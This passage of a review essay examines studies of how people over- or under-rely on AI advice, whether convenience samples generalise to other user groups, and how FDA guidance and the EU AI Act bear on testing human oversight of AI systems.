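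The 79.8% overstates how often the AI misled people, because the planted errors were ones people tend to make anyway. Participants without the chat got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Accuracy with the wrong AI was therefore 14.3 percentage points lower than without the chat, although people followed the wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Assuming the chat had no effect on people who didn't open it, only about a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right one.

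The AI was wrong about half the time, but access to it did not lower accuracy on average. The two accuracy rates with the chat average about 51%, slightly higher than the rate for people working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, quotes Shaw describing the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

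Time pressure in the second experiment lowered accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw in the chat, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the AI's right answers, so money and feedback together made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

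### Which traits predicted following

Shaw and Nave measured participants' trust in AI, need for cognition and, with a two-minute test, reasoning ability. The table shows how the odds of each behaviour in the first experiment differed for someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure.

| One standard deviation higher in | Opening the chat | Following a wrong answer, once the chat is open | Getting the puzzle right when the AI is set to be wrong |
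|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 1.64 | × 3.47 | × 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | × 0.65 | × 0.74 (not significant) | × 1.86 |
| Reasoning ability | × 0.70 (not significant) | × 0.23 | × 1.96 |

If someone with average trust followed 80% of the wrong answers, these odds imply that someone one standard deviation more trusting would follow about 93%, and someone one standard deviation better at reasoning would follow about 48%. For someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys thinking, the estimate is 75%, but the confidence interval runs from 59% to 86%, which includes 80%. People who enjoy thinking did better when the AI was wrong, but this may be because they opened the chat less often and solved more puzzles themselves. The experiment does not clearly show that they were better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had seen it.

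The combined data from all 1,372 participants show a clearer but modest effect. The odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. That ratio falls to about 13 with one standard deviation more need for cognition and to about 11 with one standard deviation more reasoning ability, and it rises to about 45 with one standard deviation more trust. A higher ratio can reflect larger gains from right answers as well as larger losses from wrong ones, as in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment.

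In the combined data, people with a higher need for cognition were also more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves, rather than follow it. That comparison depends on skill at the puzzles as well as caution towards the AI.

### People who leave decisions to others

Decision styles differ from need for cognition because they describe how people cope with having to choose, rather than what they enjoy. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these styles with 810 volunteers from 69 countries. People high in "buckpassing" prefer to leave decisions to others, and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." Vigilant people search carefully for information before they decide, and hypervigilant people decide in an anxious rush.

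Each participant judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two" (a myth). They could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for its explanation. The researchers made sure that four of the ten verdicts were wrong, and warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

People high in buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for people low in it. They also spent less time on the explanations and said they had relied on the AI more. Vigilant people spent longer on the explanations but were not clearly more or less likely to ask for a verdict.

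Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to an AI's misinformation, but their accuracy data support this only weakly. When the AI was wrong, participants who looked at its verdict judged 23% of the statements correctly, compared with 57% when they did not look. People probably looked when they were unsure, which would explain part of the gap. Overall accuracy was 68% among people high in buckpassing and 71% among those low in it, and performance did not differ significantly between decision styles.

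One would expect looking at the verdict eight percentage points more often to make only a small difference. Even if the verdict caused the whole 34-point gap, a buckpasser would get about 0.11 fewer right answers over the four statements with wrong verdicts (4 × 0.08 × 0.34) and about 0.03 more over the other six, where looking was associated with 6 points higher accuracy. The net loss is less than one percentage point. Buckpassing could matter more if buckpassers also accepted what they saw more readily, but the reported accuracy figures don't show this.

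### Students whose traits did not predict over-reliance

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) found no trait that predicted over-reliance. Fifty undergraduates first rated their programming knowledge and confidence, their knowledge of AI, their trust in it and worries about it, and how much they enjoyed thinking about programming problems. They then solved 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Six of the recommendations contained planted errors, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis.

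None of these ratings was significantly correlated with how often students followed wrong recommendations. Trust in the assistant and satisfaction with it, both measured afterwards, were significantly correlated with following wrong recommendations (r = 0.44 and 0.35). But students who enjoyed thinking about programming rejected fewer right recommendations (r = −0.31) and more often relied on the AI appropriately overall (r = 0.37).

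Several differences between the studies could explain why Shaw and Nave found links that Pitts and colleagues did not. One is sample size. Pitts and colleagues studied 50 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or stronger. Their measure of appropriate reliance combines the two kinds of error, so their reported figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between need for cognition and over-reliance. If both error rates varied equally among students and were unrelated to each other, that correlation would be about −0.2. A study of 50 people would miss a correlation of that size about seven times in ten.

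The traits that can help also depend on the task. People do better on Shaw and Nave's puzzles if they distrust their first idea, a tendency close to what tests of need for cognition and reasoning measure. Enjoying thought is less useful for finding a faulty loop if a student doesn't know the programming language, or for judging a claim about portions of dairy products.

The studies also differ in whether people had to ask for the advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, need for cognition clearly predicted who opened the chat, but not who followed a wrong answer once it was open. Buckpassing also predicted who asked. Pitts and colleagues showed every student a recommendation for every problem, so a trait that affects reliance only through how often people ask could have no effect. The dermatologists described earlier also received advice without asking, and their need for cognition had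 no significant effect on their reliance.

The timing of the trust questions may explain much of the rest. Shaw and Nave asked about trust in AI after the puzzles, when participants had already used the chat or ignored it. Pitts and colleagues asked both before and after, and only the later answers were related to over-reliance. The two studies therefore agree about trust measured afterwards. That trust may be partly a result of over-reliance, since people who miss an AI's errors have no reason to trust it less. Pitts and colleagues suspect that trust leads to acceptance, which then increases trust, but correlations can't show which comes first. Shaw and Nave's strong result for trust is therefore less useful than it looks for identifying vulnerable users in advance.

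### A safeguard that may help some people more

An interface could make people stop to think if they don't do so on their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of such "cognitive forcing functions" with 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and was right 75% of the time.

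Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing conditions, had to click for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. When the AI was wrong, they chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

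Buçinca and colleagues then split participants into two groups at the median score on a four-question test of need for cognition. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: advice at once | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: advice at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
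| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |

Over-reliance fell by 20 points among people who enjoy thinking and by 13 points among people who don't, but only the first drop was significant. The proportion who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to about 7% in the second, where the rise was again not significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups.

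A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the effect differs between them. If we treat the four averages as independent, the 7-point difference between the two falls has a margin of error of about 22 points. Forcing also helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

The people who enjoy thinking also followed the AI's wrong choice more often than the others, with or without forcing. The others more often made their own mistakes, perhaps because they found the task harder or paid less attention to both the meal and the AI. A group can therefore have a low rate of over-reliance while doing badly for other reasons.

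Although this experiment can't settle whether forcing helps unequally, the concern behind it is sound. The average effect of a safeguard depends on who is in the sample:

average effect = sum over groups of (share of the sample × effect in that group)

Suppose two groups each follow 60% of an AI's wrong answers. A warning lowers this to 40% in one group and does nothing in the other. If the first group makes up 70% of the test sample, over-reliance falls by 14 points on average (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0). The warning would pass a test that required a 10-point reduction, even though it did nothing for 30% of the participants. If the first group made up only 30% of users, the average reduction would be 6 points.

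### Later tests of forcing

Evidence since 2021 is thin. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people were given biased AI advice while judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern, but the forcing also failed on average, so a test of the average effect would have detected the failure.

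Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on a more current use of AI, where a model drafts a text and shows its plan. Before judging the draft, each of the 214 participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not make the task feel more demanding, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

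Participants' cognitive disposition and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement of the AI's response, but over-reliance depended mainly on which questions they got. This is some evidence that well-chosen questions can work for different kinds of people. However, the experiment had only about 53 people per condition and could easily have missed a difference in benefit between groups, which takes a much larger sample to detect than an average benefit.

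Shaw and Nave tested another kind of safeguard, payments and feedback. On puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong, these raised accuracy from 26.8% to 40.6% among people who used the chat at least twice, and from 41.9% to 59.9% among those who used it once or never. The gains were similar, but frequent users with the safeguard still did no better than infrequent users without it. Shaw and Nave did not report whether the benefit varied with need for cognition.

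### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Some effects of AI are so large that differences between people might seem unimportant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

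In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Averaged over the later experiments without payments, people with access to AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when there were no payments, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

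Wrong guesses carried no penalty in these conditions, so participants had little reason to decline a question. In three of the experiments, other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid off on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed this rule beside every question, people who could consult the AI declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. At the reported accuracy, each person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, and each person without it about 3 cents.

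Marcoccia and colleagues did not analyse whether the effect varied between people, but their averages put some limits on how much it could have varied. When the AI's answer appeared automatically and there was no payment, people declined 1.2% of the questions. Each person had six questions, so at most about 7 in 100 people can have declined even once, and no sizeable group, whatever its habits of thought, kept saying "I don't know".

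The size of the change must still have varied from person to person, because people differed widely in how often they declined to answer without AI. In the experiment with 843 people, those who had neither AI nor payments declined 32% of the questions on average, and the reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 38 points. The standard deviation would have been about 19 points if everyone had been equally inclined to decline. People who would otherwise have declined most of the questions therefore changed a lot, while those who always guess could not change.

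Differences between people may matter more once wrong answers cost money. In the same experiment, paid participants with AI declined an average of 8% of questions. Nearly half of them may have declined one question each, or a small minority may have declined most questions. In the second case, the payments would have protected a few people, while the rest answered almost everything.

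## What the cases share and whether one sample can stand for another

Researchers have compared many kinds of groups but have rarely measured both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. The table lists the main comparisons and the most likely cause of each difference.

| Groups compared | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets and the public, identifying aircraft | Lower among cadets | Unclear | Skill at the task |
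| Tutors and Prolific participants, judging messages | Perhaps lower among tutors | Perhaps higher among tutors | Less weight given to advice |
| Very experienced and inexperienced radiologists, reading mammograms | Much lower among the experienced | Little difference | Skill at the task |
| Dermatologists with more and fewer years of practice | Very slightly lower with experience | Very slightly higher with experience | Less trust in the AI |
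| Experienced and new users of a coding agent | Not measured | Not measured | Practice with the tool, or who keeps using it |
| Older and younger adults | Higher among older adults (medication reminders) | Probably higher among older adults (luggage images) | Working memory, which makes checking harder |
| The same readers in Japanese and English | Probably higher in Japanese | Not measured | AI accuracy and how people read hedges |
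| Turkish and American students, finding targets | Higher among Turkish students | Higher among Turkish students | Unknown |
| Speakers of African American and Standard American English, shopping | Not measured | Not measured | AI accuracy |
| Blind and sighted people, judging image descriptions | Not measured, but errors seemed more plausible to blind people | Not measured | Cost of checking |
| People who enjoy thinking more and less, solving puzzles | Perhaps lower among those who enjoy it more | Unclear | Habits of thought |

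Only the experiments with tutors, mammogram readers, dermatologists and students give usable results for both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In the first three, the more expert group followed less wrong advice, so a test of over-reliance alone would have favoured the experts. But the tutors and the experienced dermatologists also seemed to reject more right advice, which suggests they were more cautious about advice in general. Only the experienced mammogram readers followed less wrong advice without doing worse when the advice was right.

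In most rows, group membership is a proxy for something else, such as skill or the accuracy of the AI. One sample can therefore represent another population if the two are alike in these causes, even if they differ in age or country. Group membership predicts little when it is only weakly linked to the cause. For example, having more than six years of experience did not predict which radiologists gained from AI on chest X-rays.

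The table can't show how often groups differ, because researchers tend to compare groups they expect to differ. It also leaves out comparisons that showed little difference, such as the one between men and women who received pension advice.

### Who takes part in the studies

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers that tested explanations of AI decisions on people. In 99 of them (48.1%), the researchers did not report participants' country or region. Of the other 107 papers, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD samples, 11 had mixed samples and 9 had only non-WEIRD ones. In 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how far their results apply.

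A narrow sample does little harm if the conclusions are equally narrow. But 75 of the 107 papers included conclusions about users or people in general, such as "humans follow an AI when they should not". Such conclusions appeared in 72% of papers with WEIRD samples and 64% of those with mixed samples, but with only 11 mixed samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers therefore can't infer much about how varied a sample was from how broad the conclusions are.

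Peters and Carman give a reason to expect cultural differences. In psychological research, people in countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by what a person thinks or wants, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social roles and circumstances. Most AI explanations describe the system's internal workings, such as its confidence level. These may suit American users better, but none of the 206 papers tested this.

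Research on other technology has similar samples. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined 2,768 papers with human participants from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. They could identify the participants' country in only 1,076 papers. Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population, supplied 73% of the samples in those papers. Convenience probably explains much of this, since in 81% of the papers the researchers recruited people in a country where at least one of them worked.

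The non-Western share of samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, but almost all of the increase came in the first year, when the share reached 29%.

Later reviews of newer systems describe similar sampling habits. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed date from 2023 to 2025, and nearly all used lay people or online workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven eligible studies, all using online convenience panels, mostly of Americans. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed tools that help people track their emotions. Of the 35 evaluations that reported ages, 33 had participants aged 18 to 40 and only one tested people over 60. The review warns that the university members who dominate these samples may be better than others at coping with a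 model's false statements.

Some fields are better balanced geographically. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in human-like agents, counts 16 studies with American participants, 15 in Europe and 12 in Asia.

Missing information about skill may matter more than missing information about nationality, because skill is more likely to be the cause of several differences in the table. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that only 57 reported how much participants knew about the subject of the task, and only 34 reported what they knew about AI. Readers of studies that omit this information can't tell which users the participants resemble.

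*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) suggests that online workers may rely on AI more than the general population because they are familiar with technology and want to finish their tasks. The study tested only online workers, so this remains a guess.

### Evidence that convenience samples can be enough

An unrepresentative sample can still give the right answer if the effect under study is about the same for everyone. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tested this with 27 survey experiments, each run once on a nationally representative sample of Americans and again, with the same procedure, on Mechanical Turk. Most of the experiments tested how reading something changed people's social or political attitudes. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* corrects the number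 of observations analyzed from 101,745 to 69,599, because the original figure included people who did not take part in a given experiment.

Coppock and colleagues divided participants into 16 overlapping subgroups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and political party, and compared each subgroup's response in the representative sample with its response on Mechanical Turk. The two responses differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences were real. But no comparison showed a subgroup responding significantly in opposite directions in the two samples.

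Within each experiment, most subgroups responded about as strongly as the whole sample. Coppock and colleagues conclude that this similarity is the main reason the convenience samples worked. They caution that their subgroups were small, that all participants were Americans who answered online, and that the result doesn't make every sample suitable for studying every treatment.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) covered a wider range of countries, repeating 28 published psychological experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Each experiment ran in about half of the project's 125 samples. Results for 11 of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would predict, but only one effect varied even moderately. WEIRD and less WEIRD samples differed little. The results depended more on which effect was studied than on who was tested.

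This is weaker evidence about culture than it seems. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues pointed out in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) that 39% of the participants came from American samples and all the samples came from universities or Mechanical Turk. The average participant's country was culturally closer to the United States than Germany is, according to a measure based on a worldwide survey of values.

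Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also simulated projects with the same design, assuming an effect that was at full strength in the United States and absent in the most culturally distant countries. The comparison between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples detected this difference only 28% of the time. When the effect only halved in the most distant countries, the comparison detected the difference 4% of the time. Reanalysing the real data with the better measure of culture did not substantially change the results, but the reanalysis used the same unvaried samples. *Many Labs 2* therefore shows that results carry over well between students and online workers in fairly similar countries, but provides little evidence about more distant ones.

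### Direction, size and level

These projects compared the effects of a treatment, such as reading an argument, with a control condition. An effect has a direction (whether it raises or lowers something) and a size. Neither project tested whether samples agree on a level, such as the percentage of people who hold an opinion or follow wrong advice. An evaluator who wants to know how often users will err needs the level:

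error rate with a safeguard = error rate without it + effect of the safeguard

A safeguard that works lowers the error rate, so its effect is negative. If the effect is the same in two groups that started with different error rates, their rates with the safeguard will still differ.

In Chien and colleagues' drone experiment, marking the predicted collision point increased the number of routes that students accepted, and testing either the Taiwanese students or the American and Turkish students alone would have shown this. But acceptance rose by an average of 3.4 routes among the Taiwanese students and 7.7 among the American and Turkish students, who had started from about half as many. Neither the starting level nor the size of the increase in one group could have been predicted from the other group's results.

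When groups have different error rates, a warning may also prevent different numbers of errors in each. Cadets followed about 8 of every 100 wrong recommendations about aircraft, and the public followed about 18. A warning that prevented 10 of the public's errors could not prevent 10 of the cadets', because the cadets made only 8. A warning that halved both rates would prevent about 9 errors among the public and about 4 among the cadets.

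### Evidence that effects change with the sample

In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that researchers should expect effects to vary between groups and settings. Their main example is the company Opower, which told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In the first 17 experiments, with about 600,000 households, this lowered energy use by 2% on average. As the programme spread to another 8 million households, the average effect became much smaller.

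The first communities to join were richer and more concerned about the environment than later ones. They also had larger homes with easy ways to save energy, such as turning down a pool heater. The first estimate was precise because the sample was large, but the households in it were not representative of those that joined later.

An intervention can also have no effect in some groups. Bryan and colleagues describe a national US study of a short online lesson teaching students that intelligence can grow. The lesson reduced course failures in low- and middle-achieving schools but not in high-achieving ones, probably because the high-achieving schools already had enough resources to prevent failures. A warning about AI errors might similarly not help experts who would have caught the errors anyway.

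Researchers rarely collect the information needed to find such patterns. Bryan and colleagues cite a review of 154 studies of nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice. In 98% of the experiments, researchers used whatever sample was convenient, and only 18% of the studies reported even minimal information about traits that might change the effect.

Bryan and colleagues also cite evidence that seems to conflict with Coppock and colleagues' findings. When researchers repeated classic experiments behind the nudge movement in representative samples, many effects were much stronger among younger, richer and better-educated people than in the whole population. The two sets of studies tested different effects, so both results can be true. This suggests evaluators should ask what makes an effect work before assuming it will carry over to another sample.

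### What this evidence implies for reliance

None of these projects tested how people use AI advice, so each is relevant only where reliance works in a similar way to what it studied. Coppock and colleagues' experiments most resemble tests in which lay people read something and immediately give an opinion. Their results support using an online sample to test whether a chatbot's wording raises or lowers trust among the American public. The results are also consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that users of different ages, genders and education levels generally reacted similarly to a description of a faulty model.

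But Coppock and colleagues did not compare people by skill at a task, months of practice with a tool or the quality of the advice they received. Their results offer little reason to assume that online workers can represent radiologists, experienced programmers or speakers of a dialect that an AI handles badly. Bryan and colleagues' examples are closer to these cases. A tool's first users, like Opower's first households, may be best placed to benefit from it. If so, evaluators who study only those users would overestimate how well later users will do.

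Differences in skill can even reverse an effect on accuracy. If an explanation makes everyone follow an AI more often, whether or not the AI is right, accuracy will rise among people who are less accurate than the AI, like group A in the first example, and fall among those who are more accurate, like group B. Coppock and colleagues found no such reversals, but they studied attitudes, which have no right answer that one group could know better than another.

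A sample of the public can therefore show whether a design makes people follow an AI more or less, but not whether following it more would help people with different skills.

### Objections to testing by group

Cost is the most practical objection. Bryan and colleagues estimate that even a brief survey experiment on a random sample of the population can cost tens of thousands of dollars. In the United States, an experiment that measures real behaviour in such a sample can cost millions. International samples bring further problems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) excluded 481 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 1,100 across five continents. The researchers had also planned a Chinese sample, but the AI model was not accessible from China at the time.

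Evaluators do not need to test every group. They can add one that differs from the convenience sample in a likely cause of reliance, such as skill, and that will use the product for something important. With almost no extra work, researchers can record participants' skill and experience in studies they are already running. They can also state which population a result covers and why, as Peters and Carman recommend. Bryan and colleagues propose shared panels of groups such as teachers and doctors, so that research teams don't each have to recruit their own.

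Testing many groups can also produce false positives. If ten traits have no real effect and a researcher runs an independent test of each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. Coppock and colleagues found that the subgroups that responded most strongly in an original experiment were mostly not the ones that responded most strongly when it was repeated, so the first pattern was probably noise. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* warns of the same danger in its title, at a time when researchers in many fields are keen to find such differences.

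The best protection is to choose a few comparisons before seeing the data, give a reason for each and repeat any surprising result. The schools study did much of this. Its researchers registered their analysis in advance, included extra schools of the kinds where they expected weak effects, and had independent statisticians analyse the data without knowing what the variables stood for. But researchers who avoid group comparisons altogether will miss real differences. Bryan and colleagues give the example of campaigns to increase voting, which researchers have usually judged by their average effect. The campaigns widened the gap in turnout because they worked better for the majority group than for minorities.

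A third worry is that group comparisons encourage stereotypes. Peters and Carman acknowledge that sorting people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD can make each category seem uniform. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns that researchers who survey other cultures without involving the people concerned may misinterpret their answers and do harm. Broad categories can also be wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that *Many Labs 2* classed Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, another Spanish-speaking country in South America. It also counted participants at a university in the United Arab Emirates as part of the local culture, although 61% of them were migrants.

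Evaluators who test only one group still generalise about the others, because they assume that all groups behave the same way. It is safer to measure the likely cause of a difference directly. Peters and Carman suggest recording nationality, ethnicity, home language and country of residence separately, then reporting which best predicts people's responses. Results also need careful wording, because "Speakers of African American English are worse at using agents" blames the users for a difference that the experiment did not trace to them. "The agent completed fewer orders for speakers of African American English" describes a fault that a developer can look for in the product.

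The most fundamental objection is that people within a group often differ from one another more than the groups differ on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, the psychologist Niall Bolger says that the same intervention can strongly affect some people, leave others unaffected and have the opposite effect on a few. Reliance on AI varies in a similar way. Nationality explained little of the variation among the students Chien and colleagues studied. Someone's group is therefore a poor predictor of what they will do.

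But a trait that explains little of the variation can still go with a large difference in error rates. Suppose equal numbers of cadets and members of the public each receive one wrong recommendation, and 8% of the cadets and 18% of the public follow it. The average rate is 13%, and the share of the variation in these decisions that group membership explains is

((0.18 − 0.08) ÷ 2)² ÷ (0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 0.02

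Group membership accounts for only 2% of the variation, yet the public makes more than twice as many errors. An armed force deciding whether its officers can safely use the system needs to know their error rate, even though it can't use that rate to predict which officers will err.

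## Designing an evaluation that compares user populations

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration already recommends testing a finished device with at least 15 people from each distinct user population. The agency reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, but this advice isn't binding, and companies may use another method that satisfies the law.

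The FDA treats groups of users as distinct populations if their characteristics would probably affect how they use a medical device, or if they use it for different tasks. Examples include adults and children, or health professionals and lay users. It advises companies to focus on differences that could matter for the device, such as literacy, a sensory impairment or a medical specialty. Evaluators of AI advice could choose groups by the same criterion.

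The FDA revised its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of an appendix, none of which concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL reports that the agency still expects tests with each distinct user population (*FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*, 2026).

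### What 15 people can show

Fifteen people are enough to find most common problems. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants will run into it is

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A problem that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing among 15 participants (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The FDA also cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, who tested software on 60 people and checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have revealed. Samples of 15 revealed 97% of the problems on average and at least 90% in every case. Samples of five revealed 86% on average, but only 55% in the worst case.

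Testing 15 people per group is not enough to show that errors are rare, or to show reliably which group makes more of them. If none of the 15 makes an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, because a group with that rate would make no errors in about 5% of such tests (0.82¹⁵ = 0.05). Suppose an evaluator gives one wrong recommendation each to 15 cadets and 15 members of the public, and that cadets follow wrong recommendations 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets would make at least as many errors as the public in about 29% of such tests.

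The FDA describes these tests as mainly qualitative and does not intend them to measure error rates. The company watches people make errors, asks them why and improves the design. A test of AI advice with 15 people from each group might reveal that lay users misread a confidence score or that nurses overlook an alert. One of the agency's hypothetical examples describes under-reliance, with a user who ignores a device's overheating warning because of earlier false alarms.

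Some of the FDA's other advice also suits tests of reliance. Participants should not think aloud during the final test, because people don't do this in ordinary use. Companies should leave a gap of an hour to several days between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned. A study that warns people about AI errors and tests them minutes later may overstate how much the warning will help a month later.

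Companies do not have to send the FDA new human factors tests for every change to a device. The agency's public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If a company improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface, users and instructions unchanged, a short statement about human factors is enough, although the agency may still want data on accuracy.

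That makes sense for errors that come from a confusing screen, but how much people should rely on an AI also depends on its accuracy. Group B in the first example was right 90% of the time and did best by ignoring an AI that was right 80% of the time. If an update made the AI right 95% of the time, the group would do better by following it. An earlier test of appropriate reliance would no longer apply, even though nothing on the screen had changed.

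The FDA comes closer to testing reliance in its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI. It recommends assessing the person and the AI together when a person makes the final decision, for instance by having doctors read scans with and without the software. It also asks companies to plan their subgroup analyses. Most of the subgroups it lists are groups of patients, defined by traits such as sex, age and race, but the list also includes the user's skill level "when relevant". A company that claims a particular performance for a subgroup should test enough people to support the claim. Otherwise, it only needs to include a reasonable number of patients from each subgroup.

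### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, hiring and medicine. Under *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias, but the article does not mention under-reliance.

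Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a general duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. When they reduce risks, they must consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the oversight measures and, when appropriate, the system's performance for the groups "on which" deployers will use it. For recruitment software, those groups seem to be the applicants, not the recruiters who oversee it. A provider could therefore publish accuracy by applicants' age without testing whether new and experienced recruiters catch its errors equally often. None of these four articles sets a minimum number of test participants or explicitly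 requires separate results for different groups of overseers.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules without changing the wording of the four articles. The amendment allows the Commission to limit some duties for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. It also clarifies that providers and deployers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

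The AI Act's duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers must enable awareness of the bias, not prevent it. The duty also falls on providers, although over-reliance occurs in the deployer's workplace and partly depends on conditions there. Over-reliance is also hard to prove because, for many decisions, nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

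*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and know about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could give overseers faulty output and count how many errors they catch.

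A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it while its overseers miss errors. The doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial would probably have met a training requirement, but planted errors still misled them. Direct tests give better evidence but require money and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing people when the checklist gives no clear result.

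### Choosing the users, groups and errors

Developers can compare groups even if no law requires it. For example, Anthropic could repeat its dangerous-command test with new and experienced Claude Code users instead of hired testers. This would show which group oversees the agent better.

An evaluator first identifies the people who will act on the AI's output. Radiologists may be the official users of software that flags blood clots, but emergency doctors might see the flag first and act on it. The FDA advises against using a company's own employees as test participants, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

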